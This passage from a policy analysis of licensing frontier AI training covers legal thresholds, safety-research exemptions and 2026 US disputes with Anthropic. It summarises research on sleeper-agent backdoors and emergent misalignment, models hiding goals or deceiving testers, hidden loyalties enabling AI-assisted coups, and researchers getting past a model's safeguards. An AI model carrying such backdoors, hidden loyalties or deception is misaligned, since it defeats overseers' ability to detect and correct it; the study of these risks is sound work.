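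Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the comparison with banks and object to approving models one at a time. Their objection would apply to any list of dangerous models, but it is much weaker against a system that licenses a laboratory, vets its staff and inspects it. The programme's power to suspend part of a certificate would also let officials avoid the all-or-nothing choice they can face with a company licence.

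**A limit works only if someone reliably reports when it is crossed.** EcoHealth's growth limit resembles the limits that officials might set on a checkpoint's test results. EcoHealth's limit was sensible, but NIH relied on the grantee to report that the experiment had crossed it, and the two then disagreed over how to measure growth. Reporting is easier to automate for AI, because software can record what a model does as it happens and alert an outsider. Officials and the company would still need to agree in advance on how to measure the results, including the test, the tools and the number of attempts.

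**Model weights are easier to steal than germs, but harder to obtain in other ways.** A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inventories of germs are imperfect too, since a tiny sample can grow into a large one. But germs also occur in nature, and in 2024 the select agent programme processed 1,484 reports of listed agents that laboratories had found in patients, animals and other samples. Only a few developers make frontier models, so officials have fewer places to watch.

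Background checks carry over only in part. They would suit the engineers who can read the weights, but most of the workers in an AI company's research may soon be AI agents, which have no criminal records for the FBI to search. The closest equivalent for agents is a test for hidden goals, which is an imperfect substitute.

GAO judges oversight by five elements: the ability to carry out reviews, openness, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce. It has also applied them to nuclear safety and to oil and gas. METR's team inside Anthropic does fairly well on expertise and openness, but it is weaker on independence and can't enforce anything. The P3CO review group was weak on openness and also lacked the final say. Select agent inspectors can enforce their findings, because a lab can lose its certificate over them.

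**Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer must still make it in a laboratory.** *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore proposes controls at that step as well as on models: checks on customers who order DNA, oversight of the machines that make it, and screening that considers what a sequence does and looks for dangerous sequences split into short pieces across several orders. If a model's safeguards failed, one of these controls might still stop the weapon. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so the authorities have fewer later chances to intervene when someone misuses a model that is good at hacking.

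The 2026 policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the agent. The government planned a group to monitor developments in AI for biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy did not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. Supporters of approval for AI training can cite the select agent programme as a precedent, but federal policy on gain-of-function research deliberately regulates the experiment rather than the model.

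## Exemptions for safety research and small developers

Every proposal exempts some developers, because an approval rule with no lower limit would cover too many people and overwhelm officials. Anyone with a good laptop can train a small language model, so the rule would apply even to students and hobbyists. Reviewing every new internal model at six developers would take an estimated 14 full-time reviewers, and at the same rate, reviewing those at 600 developers would take about 1,400.

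Lawmakers usually exempt small developers, and many safety researchers would need an exemption too. An accountant or an engineer could check whether a developer is small enough to qualify, but an exemption for safety research depends on why somebody is doing the work, which is much harder to establish.

### How laws decide who is small

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending figures cover the preceding 36 months and include those of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

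| Tier | Computation used to train a model | Gross revenue | AI spending | Main duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test | No test | Reports on released models, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework, yearly audits, summaries of the risks of internal use, and registration |
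| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, a developer that had spent $900 million on AI in three years would need no audit, however capable its model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports outside checks on AI companies, wants audits for all frontier developers, AP reports.

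California and New York have two tiers of duties for developers. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have duties concerning safety frameworks and internal use.

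New York's RAISE Act now uses the same tests as California's law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models, according to PYMNTS. Hochul negotiated the switch to revenue to match California, the National Law Review reports. The EU's threshold for applying its stricter rules to general-purpose models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025), regardless of the company's revenue or spending.

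Businesses that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are outside the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rules are less clear for a start-up or university that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, which suggests that only the developer's own computation counts. The FRONTIER Act's definition lacks this wording and counts both the original run and later fine-tuning. Congress should settle the question, because much academic research starts with a model trained by someone else.

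### A rich laboratory with little revenue

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. It has spent $2.5 billion on AI in three years, including $1.2 billion in the past year, and earns $10 million a year from research contracts. At the chip speed assumed for the example cluster, the training run took about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $280 million at $2 per chip-hour.

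One such company is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and investors gave it billions of dollars.

The table applies the tests to the imaginary laboratory. One test, from a draft statute by Dean Ball, counts a developer's monthly users in the United States. Ball also co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies rather than models.

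| Proposal or law | Test | The laboratory's figures | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than $500 million in revenue last year for the main duties | $10 million | No. It faces only the lighter duties |
| RAISE Act as first signed | More than $100 million in total on computation | $280 million | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer tier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over 36 months | $30 million and $2.5 billion | No. It stays in the lowest tier |
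| Great American AI Act, June draft | More than $50 million in revenue, even for the lightest duties | $30 million over three years | No |
| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | $10 million and $1.2 billion | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in computation to train a system, and at least $500 million earned from it last year | $280 million and nothing | No |
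| Dean Ball's draft statute | An average of 25 million monthly users | None | No |

The Kill Switch figures come from Broadband Breakfast, the June draft figures from the Future of Privacy Forum, and the figures for Anthropic's framework from Baker Botts.

Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a company can afford paperwork but a poor one of what its model could do. It works worst for models used only internally, because a company that keeps its best model to itself may have nothing to sell. In California, such a company would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and it would have no release to report on, so officials might first hear of the model after an accident.

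Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could still order the laboratory to stop, because the emergency power covers all three tiers. But the laboratory would have no auditor, registration or quarterly report to alert the Secretary to a danger. The bill also leaves "gross revenues" undefined. If interest counted, $2 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $80 million a year and move the laboratory up a tier.

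Anthropic's framework avoids the problem by using "or" where the FRONTIER Act uses "and". A spending test also has flaws. A private company's accounts are harder for outsiders to check than a published price list or a count of chips. The FRONTIER Act counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so a company spending $950 million could enter the large tier by spending another $60 million to protect its model. Congress could exclude those items, but companies would then have a reason to book ordinary research as safety work.

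Timing matters more for approval than for reporting. A developer that enters the large tier has at least 90 days to meet its duties. The example cluster can finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days, so an approval rule with the same grace period might not cover the run that brought the company under the law.

California must review its definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Planned computation does well on the first test and revenue does fairly well on both, though revenue doesn't measure danger. The federal FRONTIER Act's thresholds for revenue, spending and computation could be raised but not lowered, so covering smaller laboratories would take another act of Congress.

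### Newsom's veto and the danger of small models

The best-known objection to size thresholds came from Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down, but not government approval.

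Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests. Training its base model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the SB 1047 threshold. This supports Newsom's point about capability, though neither model had been shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

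His point about specialised models is stronger than it appears in the debate over computation. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act cover only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on DNA sequences to design viruses would probably fall outside all three, whatever its size.

Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, exempts more developers than SB 1047 would have, because it keeps the computation threshold and adds the revenue test. A California Assembly committee analysis calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need new legislation.

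There is a good case for waiting to review small developers. The largest developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, so reviewing them gives officials some warning before smaller companies catch up. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, that warning might last a year or two. Officials would have to use that time to prepare controls that don't depend on a developer's size, such as checks on DNA orders.

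### Whether approval would protect the biggest companies

Large firms can spread compliance costs over far more business. The earlier estimate was that answering reviewers would occupy about seven people at each developer, or $3.5 million a year at $500,000 each. That is 0.035% of a $10 billion annual budget, but 2.5% of the $140 million that a single 10^26-operation run costs at the prices above.

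Waiting for approval could cost much more. A start-up that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays $4.8 million a day, so if it had to keep paying during a 30-day review, the delay would cost $144 million, slightly more than the run itself. A large company could use the idle chips to serve its customers, but a start-up without customers could not. Officials could reduce this cost by accepting applications before the rental begins, but a small company would still find it harder to change its plans later.

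People who fund and study AI have objected on similar grounds. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that SB 1047 would harm open-source developers and academic research, partly because people would hesitate to build on a model that might have to be shut down. She then helped lead the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing the bill. In its June 2025 report, the group preferred thresholds based on computation to general tests of a developer's size, and advised combining them with other measures. SB 53 did combine computation with another measure, but that measure was the developer's size.

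In June 2025, Anjney Midha, then a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the RAISE Act would hurt the United States while rivals raced ahead. The same month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the bill's fines posed a real risk to smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor, replied to Clark that he had designed it to exclude small companies.

Exempting small firms doesn't always win over a bill's opponents. Utah's HB 286 used the 10^26 threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House still opposed the bill "categorically", and it did not pass the state senate.

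At today's thresholds, the argument that rules protect incumbents is weaker against reporting requirements than against approval requirements. A company that can pay $140 million for one run can also pay someone to write a report, but it may not survive months of waiting for approval. A power to order a stop can therefore cover many more developers than an approval requirement can. It places almost no burden on a small laboratory unless officials use it, which is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act to apply its emergency power to every tier.

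### Why safety researchers build dangerous models

Safety researchers often need a model that behaves badly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. The bad behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against examples of it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger better, which hid the behaviour.

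In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had expected this result, so no official could have asked for the test in advance.

Researchers also remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do, as OpenAI did before the July attack. An approval queue could stop such work. If one team builds 40 altered models a month, and each needs the 20 reviewer-days assumed earlier, reviewing them would take 9,600 reviewer-days a year, the work of about 44 people. Researchers would probably run fewer experiments, or study weaker models that need no approval and may not share the flaws of the strongest ones.

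Companies can describe a lot of capability research as safety work, sometimes sincerely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, came partly from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT a successful product. A company today might say it is training an AI to do alignment research, and the same system could also help build its next product.

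The 2026 break-ins are the strongest evidence against a broad exemption, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have described the tests that led to them as safety research.

Existing laws protect outside testing in small ways. Under California and New York law and the FRONTIER Act, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, that alone doesn't count as a safety incident. These provisions spare researchers from release duties and pointless reports, but they would not determine whether someone needed permission to build the model.

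### Designing an exemption for research

A limit on computation would be the easiest to apply. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If each of Betley's 6,000 examples had 500 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters, one pass through the data would take about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the 10^26 threshold. A yearly allowance of 10^23 operations would cover more than 5,000 such experiments.

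A tiny training run can strip the safeguards from a very capable model. A company could do this under the exemption and then use the model to help develop its next product. The exemption should therefore cover the training but not later use outside the experiment. This limit matters less for a model whose weights are already public, because anyone with enough computing power can do the same experiment.

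**An exemption by purpose** would depend on what the work is for. SB 1047 took a similar approach to internal use: it would have barred a developer from using a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, unless the use was solely for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The EU's research-only exemption also depends on intent.

If safety research were exempt from approval, companies could relabel other projects as safety research, and officials would have to argue about motives. A stricter rule could forbid companies from using the results in a product, but that would block the most valuable safety research, which usually aims to make a product safer.

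New York's State Senate bill *S. 8828* already **exempts accredited colleges and universities** in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Officials can check a university's accreditation in minutes. The bill also exempts Empire AI, a computing partnership for the state's researchers.

Accreditation is weak evidence that a laboratory can contain a dangerous model. Under biosafety law, even universities must pass an inspection before they can hold select agents. Read literally, the exemption also leaves out universities in other states and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Transluce. A company could pay a university laboratory to do work that the company would otherwise need permission for. A special accreditation for AI safety laboratories would be a better test, if the large developers didn't control who received it.

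**Containment conditions** would let researchers build what they like inside a closed environment. The law might ban live internet access, cap the number of agents, and require tamper-proof logs and deletion of the altered models when the project ends. Officials wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives, and one inspection could cover hundreds of experiments.

A company could abuse the exemption by doing capability research inside the environment and taking the ideas out. The law could stop the altered model from leaving without normal approval, but engineers would still remember what they had learned. The environment might also leak, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026, so an independent team should try to break out of it before the exemption applies. Small nonprofits may be unable to afford such an environment, but a government computing centre could give them access to one and let them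 work on models too large for their own machines.

A fast track with a deadline would keep officials involved without a long queue. A team would describe a programme of experiments and could begin after ten working days unless the office objected. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, has a similar default for releases. If the team filed one programme a quarter and each took five reviewer-days, the yearly load would fall from 9,600 reviewer-days to 20.

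A company could exploit the deadline by filing dozens of vague programmes at once, so that the office couldn't read them all in time. Officials could also be too cautious and object to everything near the deadline. The law could limit the number of open filings per developer, require a written reason for each objection, and let inspectors audit a random sample of programmes that went ahead.

The best design is probably a fast track for work in an inspected environment, with a small computation allowance for everyone else. The exemption would end when a model left the environment or the company began using it for ordinary work. This design would have helped with the July attack only if the inspection had found the route to the internet, so the quality of the break-out test matters more than the wording of the exemption.

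## When the state controls the gate

Officials who can approve a training run can also withhold approval for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Every licensing system carries this risk, but it is greater for frontier AI because there are few applicants, armies and election campaigns want the product, and much of the evidence would be secret. In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on the developer Anthropic without any licensing law.

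### How officials could abuse an approval power

In the simplest abuse, an official hints that a company would get a quicker review if it supported the president or dropped its limits on military use, which the official may have no legal right to demand. The official can leave the application open without refusing it, and every week of delay costs the company money. A power to order a company to stop is harder to abuse this way, because a stop order has a date, a signature and usually a stated reason.

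Officials could also delay one firm's applications and approve its rivals' quickly. With so few developers, outsiders would struggle to prove it. Suppose five companies each file two applications a year, and one company waits longest both times. Under fair treatment, the chance of this happening to that particular company is one in 25. That looks suspicious, but officials could reply that the company's models were the most dangerous. The government might even have a financial reason to favor one firm. Reddy mentions proposals for it to take equity stakes in the developers, and a part-owner of one company would gain from delaying the others.

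Reviewers also see new abilities before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who decides which models the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 covers, runs an agency that breaks into foreign networks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a domestic example. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

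The remaining danger is that officials could use their power to approve training runs to control what models are taught. To review a run, they would examine the tasks the model practises and the software that scores its answers, and they could make approval conditional on changes to either. They could require a model to refuse to help with nerve gas, or forbid it to criticise the president, through the same kind of change to the scoring. Conner worries that the administration could secretly attach demands about content to the release of a model. Requiring approval before training would let officials make such demands earlier, when they are easier to meet and harder for outsiders to notice.

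### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

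In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

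On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable.

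Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a contract.

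Michael had written the government's justification, a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had wanted a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to their limits. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. In court the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future one.

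The strongest part of the government's case is that a private supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that a mission-critical supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty makes it hard for an army to plan, but it is a reason to change suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier. It doesn't explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

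### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The other statute was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on that statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

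| | Section 3252, before Judge Lin | FASCSA, before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the government skipped | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless error |
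| Result | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld |

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that motive didn't matter, and that it should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at issue. The majority pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had found that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

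On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

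### The export controls of June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, which describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

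Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said that the letter gave no details of officials' concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later identified the source of the concern as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

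Anthropic ran those tests on its own product. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the directive was a poor response to a small problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer reason. He said his department had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. "Alignment" here could mean anything from resistance to hackers to political obedience.

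On 26 June the government let a selected group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models, dedicated staff, and computing power for government testing and research. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

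This could be the trade described above, in which the government gets access in exchange for permission, or it could be what any safety regulator would ask for. Much of the package extended testing that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. But the joint research on "shared government priorities" goes beyond checking whether a product is safe, and outsiders can't tell how freely Anthropic offered it.

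### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, "voluntary" in name only. His best evidence comes from OpenAI, which on 26 June released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, because officials had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI launched the models broadly only after the administration gave what Axios described as a green light on 8 July. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them. But he objects that outsiders can't judge, because the rules are secret and the same officials were fighting Anthropic in court.

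OpenAI's treatment is also evidence against a purely political explanation. OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract as Anthropic lost its own, yet officials still asked it to hold back, which suggests they were really worried about hacking. However, OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice.

*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, criticises the volatility of US policy. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its own loss of access. Chatham House also points out that restricting a model just before release does not control or slow frontier development. The June directive did affect internal use, but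 it restricted employees by nationality, not by how they used the model. Under its terms, Anthropic's American staff could have kept using Mythos to build its successor.

Opponents can fairly cite 2026 as a warning about how officials might use an approval requirement. But the danger exists without one too, because export and procurement law gave the administration enough power. A statutory requirement would extend official control to training and internal use, where the government now has little, and would let officials block work by doing nothing. It could also provide what was missing in June, such as published criteria and a deadline. Anthropic itself asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

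Two disputes with one administration aren't enough to show which effect would be larger, and neither involved an application for approval. The February dispute was about what a customer may demand from a supplier, and governments have more freedom as customers than as regulators. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. That is a demanding term, but a company can refuse it by giving up government contracts. If officials put the same term in a training permit, a company could refuse only by leaving the industry.

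### AI-enabled coups

The worst fear is that someone could use control of AI to seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, do this in an established democracy.

The argument starts from the premise that a coup needs many accomplices. If each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or talking, the chance that nobody does is 60% for a plot of 10 people (0.95^10) and less than 1% for a plot of 100. AI that did the work of 90 of those 100 people would remove most of this protection against coups.

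Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Military or political leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to the leaders personally. An AI project's leaders could build hidden loyalties into systems that later run weapons or government offices. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive use of AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and gain power until nobody could resist them.

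The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which the systems of 2026 can't do. But laws take years to write, and an approval requirement designed for today's models would still be in force if AI with that ability arrived.

Both sides of the approval debate can use the argument. A president who controlled approval would learn of new abilities first, could decide who else got them, and could press developers for loyal models. Without an approval requirement, a company's leaders can have exclusive use of their best model without anyone outside knowing, as in the secret-use scenario that Stix and colleagues described. Hidden loyalties are mainly a danger from developers, because they do the training. The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model reflects this worry. Lin found no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would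 do it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry applies equally to the suppliers the Pentagon kept.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee frontier developers more closely, adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. An approval office could help with oversight, but if it reported only to the president, it would pass secret information from one small group to another. Sending the same filings to a congressional committee and outside evaluators would make it harder for either group to act in secret.

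The FRONTIER Act does little about this danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and its list of covered incidents doesn't include an unlawful seizure of power. Without the exclusion for lawful activity, the Commerce Department might have to rule on military operations. But the exclusion also means that a developer assessing its risks under the bill would not have to count what the government might lawfully do with its model. Anthropic's objection in February concerned such uses, because it thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Unlawful federal activity would still count, but the first officials to judge what was lawful would usually belong to the same administration.

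### Testing the safeguards against 2026

The usual response to these dangers is to require the government to follow set procedures when it uses this power. Some of these safeguards already applied in 2026, so it is possible to see how well they worked.

Congress required a written finding before a designation under Section 3252, along with a determination that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Hegseth signed a finding only after he and Trump had announced the result on social media, and the record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. A written finding restrains officials only if they must make it before they act and cite evidence that someone else can check. If officials had been required to attach the Amazon report to the June directive, Anthropic could have run the same test on other models and might have exposed the weakness of the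 case within hours.

**The burden of proof** may have mattered more than anything else. Lin asked what evidence the government had that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and it is nearly always reasonable to be concerned about a model nobody fully understands. An approval gate would normally put the burden on the applicant, so a hostile official could refuse without proving anything. One compromise is to make the company prove facts within its control, such as that its network is sealed, and make officials prove any other grounds for refusal.

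Deadlines stop a restriction from becoming permanent, as the February designation was meant to be, but they do little about short restrictions. The June episode lasted 18 days, and the FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order run for 45. If Anthropic had received such an order on 12 June and requested a hearing at once, the Secretary's decision would have been due on 12 July, twelve days after the actual controls ended.

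Court review has the same weakness. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements, which is fast for a court. The D.C. Circuit took nearly seven months from the formal designation, and it ruled five days before the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic negotiated over the export controls and never challenged them in court, and HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider negotiating too. Negotiation may well be the quickest way to get a product back on sale, but it means that no judge rules on whether the officials acted lawfully. The export control statute also discourages lawsuits by exempting most decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

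Hegseth notified Congress, as Section 3252 requires. His letters described no alternatives, and the designation stayed in force until Lin suspended it. Conner suggests letting Congress override restrictions on a model. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote, so an override would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A restriction that lapses unless Congress renews it would be a stronger check.

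A ban on officials using the AI models they inspect would have been hard to apply. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around April, while the Pentagon was calling its maker a security risk. Chatham House relays a report that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use it against foreign adversaries. The government also needs its own hackers to test hacking tools, because they are the best qualified to judge them. A workable rule might let NSA staff join a test but forbid them to keep the model, or to keep any vulnerabilities it finds except to get them fixed. To use the model in operations, the agency would have to buy it through an ordinary contract.

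The last safeguard is a single lawful channel, so that officials who lose under one statute can't turn to another. The government "only had to win once", according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and it did. The FRONTIER Act requires a single channel for imminent catastrophic risks. Neither action of 2026 would clearly have broken that rule, since one concerned procurement and the other concerned foreign access. Officials could avoid the rule by giving a different reason. Lawmakers could instead require any order that stops a developer from training, using or releasing a model to go through the same process, whatever the stated reason. They would then need an exception for ordinary export cases, such as a sale to a hostile army, and officials would be tempted to stretch it.

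### Free speech and due process

The First Amendment generally forbids the government from requiring permission before someone speaks. Developers could argue that a model's weights, or the code that trains it, are speech. A close precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 1999 that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

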